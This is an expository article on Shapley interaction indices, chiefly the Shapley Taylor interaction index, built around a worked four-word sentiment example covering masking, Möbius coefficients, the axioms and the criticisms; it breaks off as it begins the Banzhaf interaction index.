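# Higher-order Shapley interactions and the hierarchical clustering of input features

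## What does it mean for input features to interact?

Two features of a model's input interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the other. In the phrase "not bad", the word "not" has little effect on a sentiment classifier by itself, but it turns "bad" into mild praise. Separate scores for each word cannot show this effect. Shapley interaction indices measure such joint effects for pairs, triples and larger sets of features. They extend the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its individual players. Hierarchical clustering methods use these kinds of measures to arrange features into nested groups, which show the words or image regions that a model treats as a unit.

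The idea of interaction between players predates its use in machine learning. Guillermo Owen studied pairs of players in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended the theory to sets of any size in 1999. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) applied a new index to neural networks in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. They expected strong interactions there because deep networks build higher-order representations, such as image filters, out of raw pixels. They also thought measuring interactions could help diagnose faulty models, since a sentiment model that shows no interaction between a negation and the word it modifies needs fixing.

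### Explaining one prediction

Local attribution explains a single prediction, such as a patient's risk estimate, while global methods describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A local method usually returns one number per feature, where a feature is one unit of the input, such as a word, a region of pixels or a column in a table.

In a linear model $f(x)=\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_nx_n$, feature $i$ contributes $\beta_i(x_i-\tilde x_i)$ relative to a reference input $\tilde x$, and the contributions add up exactly to $f(x)-f(\tilde x)$. In other models, the effects of features may not separate this way. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the weather. If the model's sensitivity to wind speed changes with temperature, the contributions of wind speed and temperature can't be fully separated.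 An attribution method still returns one number for each feature, but nobody can detect the interaction from those two numbers.

### The value function and masking

Game theory offers a way to describe interactions between features, because a cooperative game assigns a worth to every group of players, not only to each player. Here the players are the $n$ features of one input, which form the set $N$. For each subset $S$ of $N$, the value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The baseline is therefore $v(\emptyset)$, and the prediction to be explained is $v(N)$.

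Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so the analyst has to choose how to represent an absent feature, which is called masking. The obvious way to mask a word is to delete it, but this can make the input ungrammatical. In an example from *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), deleting "is" from "This movie is great" leaves "This movie great", which may make the model behave erratically. A common alternative is to replace the missing feature with a fixed, neutral value. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, used a padding token for missing words and the average pixel strength for missing parts of an image. Dhamdhere and colleagues set a missing word's embedding (the vector of numbers that represents the word in the network) to zero, and for tabular data they used the column's mean over the training set.

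With a fixed reference input $x'$, the value function is

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $x_S$ holds the true values of the features in $S$ and $x'_{\bar S}$ holds the reference values of all the others. Instead of one reference, the analyst can draw many replacement values from data and average the outputs. There are two ways of drawing them. Marginal (or interventional) masking draws the missing values without regard to the features that remain. Conditional masking draws only values that go with the remaining ones, which gives $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out, the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent in the data.

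Researchers disagree about which of the two is right. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing explanation methods all simulate removing features in some way, and argued that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *Finding Structure in Language Models* reports the opposing argument from causality theory that removing a feature is an intervention, which should break the link between that feature and the rest, so conditioning on the rest is a mistake. Either way, $v$ depends on the mask as well as the model, so changing the mask can change the interactions even when the model stays the same.

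### Four words as a game

A small invented game makes the definitions concrete. Take the four words "not very bad film" and a score for positive sentiment, in arbitrary units. Five ingredients make up the score:

- "bad" contributes −6;
- "film" contributes +1;
- "not" and "bad" together contribute +8;
- "very" and "bad" together contribute −2;
- "not", "very" and "bad" together contribute +3.

An ingredient counts only if all its words are present, and $v(S)$ is the sum of the ingredients that count. The numbers roughly match how English works, though they don't come from a trained model. "Very bad" is worse than "bad", and "not bad" is mildly good. Four words have $2^4=16$ subsets, but "film" adds 1 regardless of which other words are present, so the table needs only eight rows, one for each subset of the other three words.

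| Words present | $v$ without "film" | $v$ with "film" |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 |
| not | 0 | 1 |
| very | 0 | 1 |
| bad | −6 | −5 |
| not, very | 0 | 1 |
| not, bad | 2 | 3 |
| very, bad | −8 | −7 |
| not, very, bad | 3 | 4 |

The full phrase scores $v(N)=4$. "Not" alone scores 0, much as Chen and colleagues expected for a real film review that began "It is not heartwarming or entertaining". The word matters a great deal to the negative verdict on that review but carries no sentiment in isolation, so a method that scored each word by itself would miss its importance.

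### The Shapley value

The remedy is to look at what a word adds to the words already there. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a set $S$ is $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. It depends on $S$: "not" adds 0 to the empty phrase, 8 to "bad" and 11 to "very bad". The Shapley value averages these contributions over all orders in which the features could arrive, each order being equally likely:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

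The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. In the example, "film" adds 1 wherever it arrives, so what each of the other three words adds depends only on the order of those three. There are six such orders.

| Order of arrival | "not" adds | "very" adds | "bad" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, bad | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| not, bad, very | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| very, not, bad | 0 | 0 | 3 |
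| very, bad, not | 11 | 0 | −8 |
| bad, not, very | 8 | 1 | −6 |
| bad, very, not | 11 | −2 | −6 |
| **Average** | **5** | **0** | **−2** |

The Shapley values are therefore 5 for "not", 0 for "very", −2 for "bad" and 1 for "film".

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions at once:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. Here $5+0-2+1=4$.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get the same score.
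- **Dummy.** A feature that adds nothing to any set scores zero. A common variant covers features that always add the same amount, as "film" does, and gives them that amount.
- **Linearity.** If one game is the sum of two others, each feature's score in it is the sum of its scores in the two, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the scores by the same constant.

The proof's value for explaining models is open to doubt. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, object that the axioms constrain only how an analyst aggregates the values of subsets, not the choice of value function, and that no sharing rule can correct a badly chosen one. They regard efficiency as the one condition of the four that matters for explanation, since it ties the scores to the quantity under study, but many rules other than Shapley's also satisfy it.

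The word "very" has a Shapley value of zero, the same as a word with no influence, even though it does influence the output. It lowers the score of "bad" by 2 and raises the score of "not bad" by 1. These effects cancel because the first occurs in one of the six orders in which the words can be added, and the second occurs in two. They don't cancel under other weights. For example, the Banzhaf value, which averages marginal contributions over all subsets with equal weight, gives "very" −0.25.

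Even the Shapley values of all four words together do not show whether the words interact. Imagine a second model in which the words do not interact: "not" always adds 5, "very" 0, "bad" −2 and "film" 1. This model and the running example both give the full phrase a score of 4, and in both, the words' Shapley values are these four numbers. But deleting "not" lowers the second model's score to −1 and the running example's to −7.

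### The discrete derivative

To find the joint effect of two features, compare what they add together with what each adds separately. For a context $T$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, the discrete derivative of the pair is

$$\delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

If $j$ adds the same amount whether or not $i$ is there, the result is zero. For "not" and "bad" with no other words present, it is $2-0-(-6)+0=8$. The general formula, for a set $S$ of any size and a context $T$ outside it, is an alternating sum over the subsets of $S$:

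$$\delta_Sv(T)=\sum_{W\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|W|}\,v(T\cup W).$$

The formula gives the part of the change from adding $S$ to $T$ that no smaller subset of $S$ accounts for. For a single feature, it reduces to the marginal contribution.

Like a marginal contribution, the interaction between two features depends on which other features are present, and it can change sign. "Very" and "bad" have a discrete derivative of −2 on their own and +1 when "not" is present, because intensifying a negated word makes the phrase more positive. "Not" and "very" have a discrete derivative of 0 on their own and 3 when "bad" is present. An interaction index has to reduce these context-dependent values to one number per set, and the competing indices differ in how they do it.

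A positive interaction means that the features' joint effect on the output is higher than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that it is lower. When the features are words, the sign does not show whether they agree in meaning. If the output measures positive sentiment, "very" and "bad" have a negative interaction because "very" strengthens "bad", while "not" and "bad" have a positive one because "not" counteracts "bad".

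### Möbius coefficients and pure interaction

With the empty set as context, the discrete derivative has a name of its own. The Möbius coefficient of a set $T$ is

$$a(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S),$$

the part of the value that appears only when all the members of $T$ are present. Game theorists also call it the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. Il Idrissi and colleagues give a recursive version that is easier to picture: take $v(T)$ and subtract the coefficients of all the smaller sets inside $T$. The phrase "not very bad" scores 3. Its smaller sets have coefficients of −6 ("bad"), +8 ("not", "bad") and −2 ("very", "bad"), which sum to 0, so the three words together have a coefficient of 3.

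This is one of the five ingredients that defined the example, and the other four are Möbius coefficients as well. All other sets of words have a coefficient of zero. Adding coefficients back up recovers the game:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}a(T).$$

*Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) notes that no other set of numbers has this property. The coefficients therefore contain the same information as the table of 16 values, sorted by which words are responsible. The discrete derivative of $S$ in a context $T$ is the sum of $a(S\cup W)$ over all subsets $W$ of $T$, which is why it depends on the context. For "not" and "bad" next to "very", the sum is $8+3=11$.

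The building block behind all this is the unanimity game. For a non-empty set $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ has the value 1 for every set that contains all of $T$ and 0 for every other set. It is interaction in its purest form, since one missing member brings the value to nothing. (When $T$ has a single member, it is just that member's own effect.) Any game with $v(\emptyset)=0$ is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and the weights are the Möbius coefficients. The running example is

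$$v=-6\,u_{\text{bad}}+u_{\text{film}}+8\,u_{\text{not,bad}}-2\,u_{\text{very,bad}}+3\,u_{\text{not,very,bad}}.$$

Sarpong and Commey use this decomposition to sketch why the Shapley value is unique, and the argument is short. In a unanimity game the players outside $T$ add nothing, so the dummy condition gives them zero. Those inside $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency makes the scores sum to 1. Each member must get $1/|T|$. Linearity carries the result over to every weighted sum:

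$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{a(T)}{|T|}.$$

The Shapley value splits each Möbius coefficient equally among the features that jointly produce it. "Not" gets half of 8 and a third of 3, which makes 5. "Bad" gets $-6+4-1+1=-2$. "Very" gets half of −2 and a third of 3, so the shares from its two interactions cancel and its total is again 0. The equal split loses information because the total for "very" doesn't show which sets its shares of −1 and +1 came from. Interaction indices keep some of that information by scoring sets of features as well as single ones.

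### Interaction and correlation

Interaction, in this sense, is a property of a model's output, while correlation is a property of the data, and either can occur without the other. The model $x_1x_2$ has an interaction even if its inputs are independent, while $x_1+x_2$ has none, however strongly its inputs are correlated. Butler and colleagues make the same distinction. In practice, masking can blur it. Under conditional masking, a known $x_1$ also carries information about the absent $x_2$, so the correlation affects $v$. If both inputs are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the additive model $x_1+x_2$ acquires a Möbius coefficient of $-\rho(x_1+x_2)$ for the pair. Under the same assumptions, Il Idrissi and colleagues found terms in $\rho$ in both Shapley values for the model $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, although $\rho$ appears nowhere in the model. Scores for a whole dataset have a related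 problem. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) presents a case in which an interaction and a correlation cancel exactly, so that each subset of features explains the same share of the target's variance as it would if neither were present.

### Trees of features

A twenty-word input has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples of words, too many to read through to understand one prediction. Hierarchical clustering replaces a full list of interactions with a tree called a dendrogram. Its leaves are the single features, each inner node joins the clusters below it into a larger one, and the root contains the whole input. In many drawings, the height of a node shows how strongly or weakly its parts belong together. Cutting the tree at some height gives a flat set of groups.

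An algorithm can build the tree from the bottom up or from the top down. Agglomerative clustering starts with single features and repeatedly merges the two most closely related clusters. Divisive clustering starts with the whole input and splits it, usually where the parts are least related. Divisive clustering has more options for its first step. Four words form six pairs that could merge first, but they can be split into two groups in seven ways, and the number of possible splits roughly doubles with each additional word.

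Merging also needs a rule, called the linkage, for comparing clusters that contain several features. Suppose the size of each pair's Möbius coefficient measures how closely two words belong together. "Not" and "bad" merge first, at 8. "Very" has a closeness of 2 to "bad" and 0 to "not". Its closeness to the new cluster is therefore 2 under single linkage, which takes the largest value, 0 under complete linkage, which takes the smallest, and 1 under average linkage. Under complete linkage, "very" is then no closer to the cluster than "film", a word that interacts with nothing. All three rules use only pairwise values, so the +3 that "not", "very" and "bad" produce together does not affect the result.

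Many methods for text and images add a contiguity constraint, which lets only neighbouring words or regions share a cluster. This keeps the groups readable as phrases or patches, but it can prevent the features with the strongest interaction from merging first. In "not very bad", "not" and "bad" interact most strongly, but "very" stands between them, so "very" and "bad" merge first and "not" joins them later.

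## How does the Shapley Taylor index divide a prediction?

The Shapley value for "very" is 0 because its share of −1 in one joint effect and its share of +1 in another cancel. Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the Shapley Taylor interaction index (STII), which reports joint effects separately up to a size that the analyst chooses, called the order of explanation, $k$. At $k=1$ only single features get scores, and these are the Shapley values. At $k=2$ pairs get scores too, and at $k=3$ so do triples. At every order the scores add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.

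### Scores from random orderings

As with the Shapley value, the definition has the features arrive one at a time in a random order $\pi$. For a set $S$ with exactly $k$ members, let $\pi^S$ be the features that arrive before every member of $S$. The score of $S$ is the discrete derivative in the context $\pi^S$, averaged over all orderings. For a set with fewer than $k$ members the ordering plays no part, and the score is the discrete derivative at the empty set:

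$$\mathcal I^k_S=\begin{cases}\delta_Sv(\emptyset) & \text{if } |S|<k,\\[2pt] \mathbb E_\pi\bigl[\delta_Sv(\pi^S)\bigr] & \text{if } |S|=k.\end{cases}$$

At order 2, each single word in "not very bad film" gets the amount it adds to the empty phrase, which is −6 for "bad", 1 for "film" and 0 for "not" and "very". For the pair "not" and "bad", the discrete derivative depends on which words come before both of them in an ordering. In the order film, very, bad, not, those words are "film" and "very", and the derivative is 11. If "bad" comes first, the context is empty and the derivative is 8. "Film" never changes the derivative, so it is 11 when "very" comes before both "not" and "bad", which happens in a third of the orderings, and 8 otherwise. The pair's score is the average over all orderings, $\tfrac23\cdot 8+\tfrac13\cdot 11=9$.

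The same calculation gives $\tfrac23\cdot(-2)+\tfrac13\cdot 1=-1$ for "very" and "bad", and $\tfrac23\cdot 0+\tfrac13\cdot 3=1$ for "not" and "very". Pairs that include "film" score 0. The total is $-6+1+9-1+1=4$, the score of the full phrase.

Nobody has to list the orderings to compute this. For a set $T$ with $t$ members to be exactly the features that precede $S$, the members of $T$ must fill the first $t$ places and a member of $S$ must come next. The rest can follow in any order. That leaves $t!\cdot k\cdot(n-t-1)!$ of the $n!$ orderings, so for $|S|=k$

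$$\mathcal I^k_S=\frac{k}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{\delta_Sv(T)}{\binom{n-1}{t}}.$$

In the example, the empty context gets a weight of 1/2 and each of the other three contexts gets 1/6.

These weights favour small contexts. For a pair in a twenty-word input, the empty context has a weight of 1/10, while the context of all 18 other words has a weight of 1/190. Each outside feature arrives before all $k$ members of $S$ with probability $1/(k+1)$, so the context contains, on average, a third of the other features for a pair and a quarter for a triple.

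The sum covers every subset of the other features, so the computation needed for an exact value doubles with each added feature. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling orderings or restricting the calculation to a few influential features. Researchers have since looked for classes of model in which the sum simplifies. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) derives a closed form of STII for tree models. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (2025) rewrites the index in tensor algebra and argues that the difficulty lies in how the model is represented rather than in the index itself.

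### The fifth axiom

STII is the only index that satisfies five axioms, four of which adapt Shapley's conditions to sets. Linearity now applies to the score of every set, and under symmetry, relabelling the features only relabels the scores. The dummy axiom also gives zero to every set of two or more features that includes one like "film", which always adds the same amount. Efficiency now applies to the sum of the scores of all non-empty sets of up to $k$ features.

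The fifth axiom, interaction distribution, is new. In the unanimity game $u_T$, any set strictly inside $T$ with fewer than $k$ members must score zero. A smaller group therefore gets no share of a larger group's joint effect unless the smaller group already has the maximum size, $k$. At order 3, the +3 that "not", "very" and "bad" produce together goes entirely to the triple. At order 2, triples have no score, so the +3 goes to the pairs, and the single words still get none of it.

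Dhamdhere and colleagues show why a fifth axiom is necessary with the example of a pure interaction among three features, scored up to order 2. The dummy axiom gives zero to any set containing a feature outside the interaction. By symmetry, the three single features each have score $a$ and the three pairs each have score $b$. Efficiency then requires $3a+3b=1$, which has infinitely many solutions. STII takes $a=0$ and $b=\tfrac13$. One alternative is to apply the Shapley value again, to the Shapley values themselves, which gives each feature 1/9 and each pair 2/9 (1/9 for each ordering of its members). This also satisfies efficiency, and Dhamdhere and colleagues left open which axiom would lead to it.

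The uniqueness theorem is therefore only as persuasive as the fifth axiom. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) describes that axiom as much less natural than Shapley's own. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) classifies attribution and interaction methods by how they distribute pure interactions, and concludes that the right method depends on the analyst's goal. On that view, the interaction distribution axiom suits analysts who want scores below order $k$ to exclude interactions among larger sets of features, but others have no particular reason to adopt it.

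### Why no other index fits

As in the proof for the Shapley value, linearity means we only need to find the scores in each unanimity game $u_T$, where $T$ has $t$ members.

The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to every set with a member outside $T$, and interaction distribution does the same for every set strictly inside $T$ that has fewer than $k$ members. If $t<k$, only $T$ itself is left, and efficiency gives it the whole value of 1. If $t\ge k$, the $\binom tk$ subsets of $T$ with $k$ members are left. Their scores are equal by symmetry and add up to 1 by efficiency, so each must be $1/\binom tk$.

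The other half of the proof checks that the definition by orderings obeys all five axioms. For efficiency, when $t\ge k$, the discrete derivative $\delta_Su_T(\pi^S)$ is 1 if $S$ consists of the last $k$ members of $T$ to arrive, and 0 for every other set of size $k$. In each ordering, one set therefore gets all the credit for an interaction. If the words arrive in the order "not", "very", "bad", the +3 goes to "very" and "bad" at order 2. At order 1 it goes to "bad", the last arrival, as in the Shapley value.

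Combining the unanimity games gives a version of STII in Möbius coefficients:

$$\mathcal I^k_S=\begin{cases}a(S) & \text{if } |S|<k,\\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{a(T)}{\binom{|T|}{k}} & \text{if } |S|=k.\end{cases}$$

The Shapley Taylor index gives each set of features, up to the top order, its own coefficient. It then splits each larger interaction equally among the top-order sets within that interaction.

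### How the scores change with the order

This formula is why the scores of "not very bad film" change with $k$. Sets missing from the table below score zero at every order.

| Set | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| very | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bad | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| film | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| not, bad | | 9 | 8 |
| very, bad | | −1 | −2 |
| not, very | | 1 | 0 |
| not, very, bad | | | 3 |
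| **Total** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

At order 2, the index splits the three-word effect of +3 equally among the three pairs inside it, which raises their scores from 8 to 9, from −2 to −1 and from 0 to 1. At order 3, the triple gets its own score of +3, and the pairs' scores return to their Möbius coefficients. The order-3 scores sum to $-6+1+8-2+3=4$. Order 4 would change nothing, because the example has no four-word interaction. In general, the scores stop changing once $k$ reaches the size of the largest interaction in the model.

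The scores of single words change only once, between order 1 and order 2. The score of "not" drops from 5 to 0 because everything it contributes depends on "bad", and at order 2 the index assigns that contribution to pairs. The single-word scores at order 2 make sense only alongside the pair scores, because a reader who sees only the 0 for "not" might think the word unimportant.

At order 2, the pair "not" and "very" scores 1, even though the two words have no joint effect when no other words are present. This score is a third of a three-word effect, but the order-2 output doesn't show that.

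### The Taylor series behind the name

A Taylor series expresses a function's value at one point through its derivatives at another. STII does something similar: it accounts for the model's output on the full input mostly through its behaviour near the empty one. To make this exact, one needs a continuous version of $v$. Include each feature $i$ independently with probability $p_i$, and let $g$ be the expected value of the result:

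$$g(p_1,\dots,p_n)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}v(S)\prod_{i\in S}p_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-p_i).$$

This is the multilinear extension of the game. When every probability is 0 or 1, it agrees with $v$. For the running example it simplifies to

$$g=-6\,p_{\text{bad}}+p_{\text{film}}+8\,p_{\text{not}}p_{\text{bad}}-2\,p_{\text{very}}p_{\text{bad}}+3\,p_{\text{not}}p_{\text{very}}p_{\text{bad}}.$$

Now raise all the probabilities together from 0 to 1. With a common probability $p$, the function becomes $h(p)=-5p+6p^2+3p^3$, which runs from $h(0)=0$ to $h(1)=4$. A first-order Taylor expansion at 0, with its remainder written as an integral, gives

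$$h(1)=h(0)+h'(0)+\int_0^1(1-p)\,h''(p)\,dp=0-5+9.$$

The −5 is the sum of the single-word scores at order 2, and the 9 is the sum of the pair scores. Expanding one step further gives $-5+6+3$, the totals for single words, pairs and the triple at order 3. The remainder is exact, and STII assigns all of it to the sets of size $k$.

The individual scores come from splitting these terms by feature. Write $\partial_Sg$ for the derivative of $g$ with respect to the probabilities of all the features in $S$. If $|S|<k$, the score of $S$ is $\partial_Sg$ at the origin. If $|S|=k$, it is

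$$\mathcal I^k_S=\int_0^1k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\partial_Sg(p,\dots,p)\,dp.$$

For "not" and "bad" the derivative along the path is $8+3p$, and the integral of $2(1-p)(8+3p)$ from 0 to 1 is 9, as before. The factor $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ is largest at $p=0$, where almost no features are present, so the index again gives more weight to small contexts. When $k=1$ the factor is constant, and the formula reduces to Owen's older result that the Shapley value is an integral of the gradient of $g$ along the diagonal.

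Dhamdhere and colleagues raised the possibility of applying the same expansion to the model itself, with its continuous inputs, by integrating second derivatives. They didn't know which axiom would make such a method unique, or how well it would work for networks with ReLU activations, whose second derivatives may not be well defined. Sarpong and Commey list a continuous method alongside STII, Integrated Hessians, by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that it applies Integrated Gradients (a continuous relative of the Shapley value) twice, so it isn't quite the Taylor method and is closer to the twice-applied Shapley value than to STII.

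### Three applications from 2020

The paper is mainly theoretical, but Dhamdhere and colleagues also applied STII to three models, all now dated. The first was a convolutional neural network that classified film reviews by sentiment. They ran it on a hundred test examples and picked out word pairs with large interactions. They published five of these pairs, giving each interaction as a fraction of the total change in the model's score.

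| Review text | Interaction | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" | 0.778 | Negation |
| "Watching these eccentrics is both inspiring and pure joy" | 0.1 | "Both" intensifies "inspiring" |
| "A crisp psychological drama (and) a fascinating little thriller" | 0.48 | "Crisp" counts for more at the start of a review, next to "A" |
| "With three excellent principal singers, a youthful and good-looking diva" | −0.224 | The interaction has the opposite sign to the words' own effects |
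| "Australian actor/director John Polson and … make a terrific effort" | −0.545 | Sentiment in the third person counts for less |

Scores of opposite sign can offset each other, so these fractions are not percentages of a whole. In the running example, the fraction for "not" and "bad" at order 2 would be 9/4.

The negation example is the most convincing result because the paper argued in advance that a sound sentiment model must show such an interaction. The interpretations of "crisp" and "terrific" came after the results were computed. The network could plausibly have learned to associate an opening "A" with praise, or to give third-person sentiment less weight because reviewers usually write in their own voice. But the paper reports no test of either idea, such as moving "crisp" to the middle of the sentence. Five examples chosen from a hundred reviews are also weak evidence of how often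 the strongest pairs make sense to a reader.

The second model was a random forest that predicted Boston house prices from 13 features, with 385 houses for training and 121 for testing. Most of its influential pairs of features were substitutes. When the predicted price was below average, for example, the features' separate effects were negative and their interactions positive, so two features together lowered the price by less than the sum of their separate effects. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to correlation between the features. Correlation must have acted through what the forest learned, because they masked each absent feature with its training mean regardless of the others. For instance, either of two related features might have been enough to send a house down the same branch. The explanation is reasonable, but they offer no further evidence for it.

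The third was QANet, a network that answers a question by marking a span of words in a paragraph. Earlier analyses had asked whether such models ignored important words in the question. Interactions showed which words in the paragraph the question words matched. In one of the two published examples, "percentage" in the question interacted with "percent" in the paragraph, and in the other, "total touchdowns" in the question matched the same phrase in the paragraph. Scores for single words could not have shown these matches, since a match needs both words. Of the three applications, this one gives the strongest reason to measure interactions, although it gives no reason to prefer STII to any other interaction index.

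### Two formulas with known answers

The paper's case for STII in particular rests on small functions where a good answer is clear in advance. For $x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$, where each feature is present (1) or absent (0), one would expect each feature to score 1 and the three pairs to share $c$ equally, and STII gives these scores at order 2.

The other function is a majority vote, which equals 1 if at least half of the features are present and 0 otherwise. With three or more features, each individual feature scores 0 at order 2, and the pairs share the value of 1 equally. Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that majority functions are "all about interaction", which they find intuitively reasonable.

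This tidy result changes with the order of the index. In *Joint Shapley values*, Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021) computed the scores for the three-feature majority vote at orders 2 and 3. At order 2 each pair scores 1/3. At order 3 each pair scores 1 and the triple scores −2. The Möbius coefficients explain both results. Any two features are enough to win, so each pair has a coefficient of 1. The three pairs sum to 3, but a win is worth only 1, so the triple has a coefficient of −2. At order 2 the index divides that −2 equally among the pairs, which leaves each with 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues had called −2 non-intuitive when the older Shapley interaction index produced it for the same triple, but their own index gives the same number at order 3.

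### Small contexts and an overloaded top order

The most serious objection to STII is that its scores below order $k$ depend only on what the model does when nearly all features are missing. For every $k$ above 1, a single feature's score is its effect on the empty input, so it does not reflect the feature's effect in larger contexts. Harris and colleagues note that this is by design, and that the single scores do not measure a feature's expected contribution.

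Tsai and colleagues show the consequences with an invented team of 11 people. One person alone earns nothing, because the task needs at least two. A larger team earns 1 unit per member, minus a penalty $p$ for each pair of members, who may fail to cooperate. It seems natural to attribute about 1 to each person and about $-p$ to each pair. With $p=0.1$, STII at order 2 gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, which has the wrong sign. Two people who join a team of two or more have a joint effect of −0.1, but in the empty context, where they start with nobody else, their joint effect is 1.9 because neither can do the task alone. STII gives that one context enough weight to make the average positive.

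With $p=0.2$ the full team earns exactly 0, so all 66 scores at order 2 are zero, even though a team of five or six would earn 3 units. Symmetry and efficiency force the Shapley values to be zero as well. At order 2, these two conditions would also allow positive scores for people to offset negative scores for pairs, but STII rules this out because it fixes the single scores at the empty set.

In their second example, STII fails in the opposite direction. Building turbines in a family wind-energy business gets cheaper per unit as more members join, so one would expect positive interactions. But a single member can start without any building cost. STII gives each member 3 and each pair −0.29. Both games have a special rule for very small groups, which makes them hard cases for this index in particular.

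Neural networks may well resemble them, though. A text classifier learns from whole sentences, and its output for one word among zero vectors can be as unrepresentative as the earnings of a one-person team. The same concern applies to image models. In *Technical Note*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) separate the interaction between two pixels or regions by how many others are present. For example, a pair of eyes should interact only when enough of the surrounding face is visible. At order 2, STII would give most of its weight to contexts with less than half of the image.

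The sets of size $k$ have a different problem because their scores also include the effects of all larger interactions. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) likewise describes interaction distribution as an axiom that favours the maximum order. If a model responded only to a fixed phrase of twenty words, STII at order 2 would give each of the 190 pairs 1/190 of the effect, and the result would look like many faint pairwise interactions instead of one interaction among twenty words. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge this and call the top-order scores "reductive". They argue that any efficient index with a limited order has to assign the larger effects to smaller sets, and that the Shapley value goes further by assigning them all to single features. Raising $k$ helps, but it takes more computation and makes the explanation longer. For twenty words, the number of scores grows from 20 at order 1 to 210 at order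 2 and 1,350 at order 3.

That defence applies only to the top-order scores. Raising $k$ from 2 to 3 separates pairs from triples, but the pair scores are then computed in the empty context, as the single-feature scores still are. At $k=n$ every score is a Möbius coefficient, so no score mixes the effects of different subsets. But no score averages over contexts either, and the reader has $2^n-1$ numbers to interpret.

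Both weaknesses show up when someone uses the scores to predict the model's output on part of the input. At order 2, the scores inside "not bad" add up to $-6+9=3$, but the model's output for the phrase is 2. Those inside "very bad" add up to −7, but the output is −8. Efficiency guarantees a correct sum only for the full input. Tsai and colleagues designed their own index, Faith-Shap, to keep such gaps small across all subsets.

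## Why do other interaction indices give different numbers?

"Not" and "bad" have a discrete derivative of 8 when "very" is absent and 11 when it is present, so a single score for the pair depends on how much weight each context gets. STII gives a third of the weight to the context with "very", so its score is 9. The other main indices give it half, so their score is 9.5. The scores for single words differ much more. Only in some indices do all the scores add up to the change in the model's output, and there is more than one way to make them add up.

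### The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index (SII), which Grabisch and Roubens published in 1999, also has the features arrive in random order, but the members of $S$ arrive together, as if fused into one player. The score is the average discrete derivative in the context of the features that came before:

$$I^{\text{SII}}_S=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\delta_Sv(T).$$

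Every size of context gets the same total weight. For a pair in a twenty-word input there are 19 possible sizes, so the empty context has a weight of 1/19, compared with 1/10 in STII. On average the context contains half of the other words instead of a third. In Möbius coefficients the formula is shorter:

$$I^{\text{SII}}_S=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{a(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

In "not very bad film", each pair inside the three-word interaction therefore gets half of that interaction's +3. The pair scores are 9.5 for "not" and "bad", −0.5 for "very" and "bad", and 1.5 for "not" and "very". The triple scores 3, and the single words score their Shapley values, which are 5, 0, −2 and 1 in word order.

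SII satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and a fourth axiom, the recursive axiom. This axiom requires the score of $i$ and $j$ to equal the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always present, minus its Shapley value when $j$ is always absent. The Shapley value of "not" is 9.5 when "bad" is always present and 0 when "bad" is always absent, so the pair's score is 9.5. The axiom extends this rule to larger sets, so the scores of single features determine all the others.

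SII does not satisfy efficiency. Tsai and colleagues point out that the Shapley values of the single features already add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, so efficiency could hold only if the scores of all the larger sets summed to zero. In the example, those scores sum to 13.5, which brings the total to 17.5, although the phrase scores only 4. SII also has no order of explanation, so a pair's score is the same whether or not the analyst also scores triples.

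### The Banzhaf interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens defined a second index with the same recursive axiom, starting from the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value. It gives every context equal weight:

$$I^{\text{Bz}}_S=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-|S|}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\delta_Sv(T).$$

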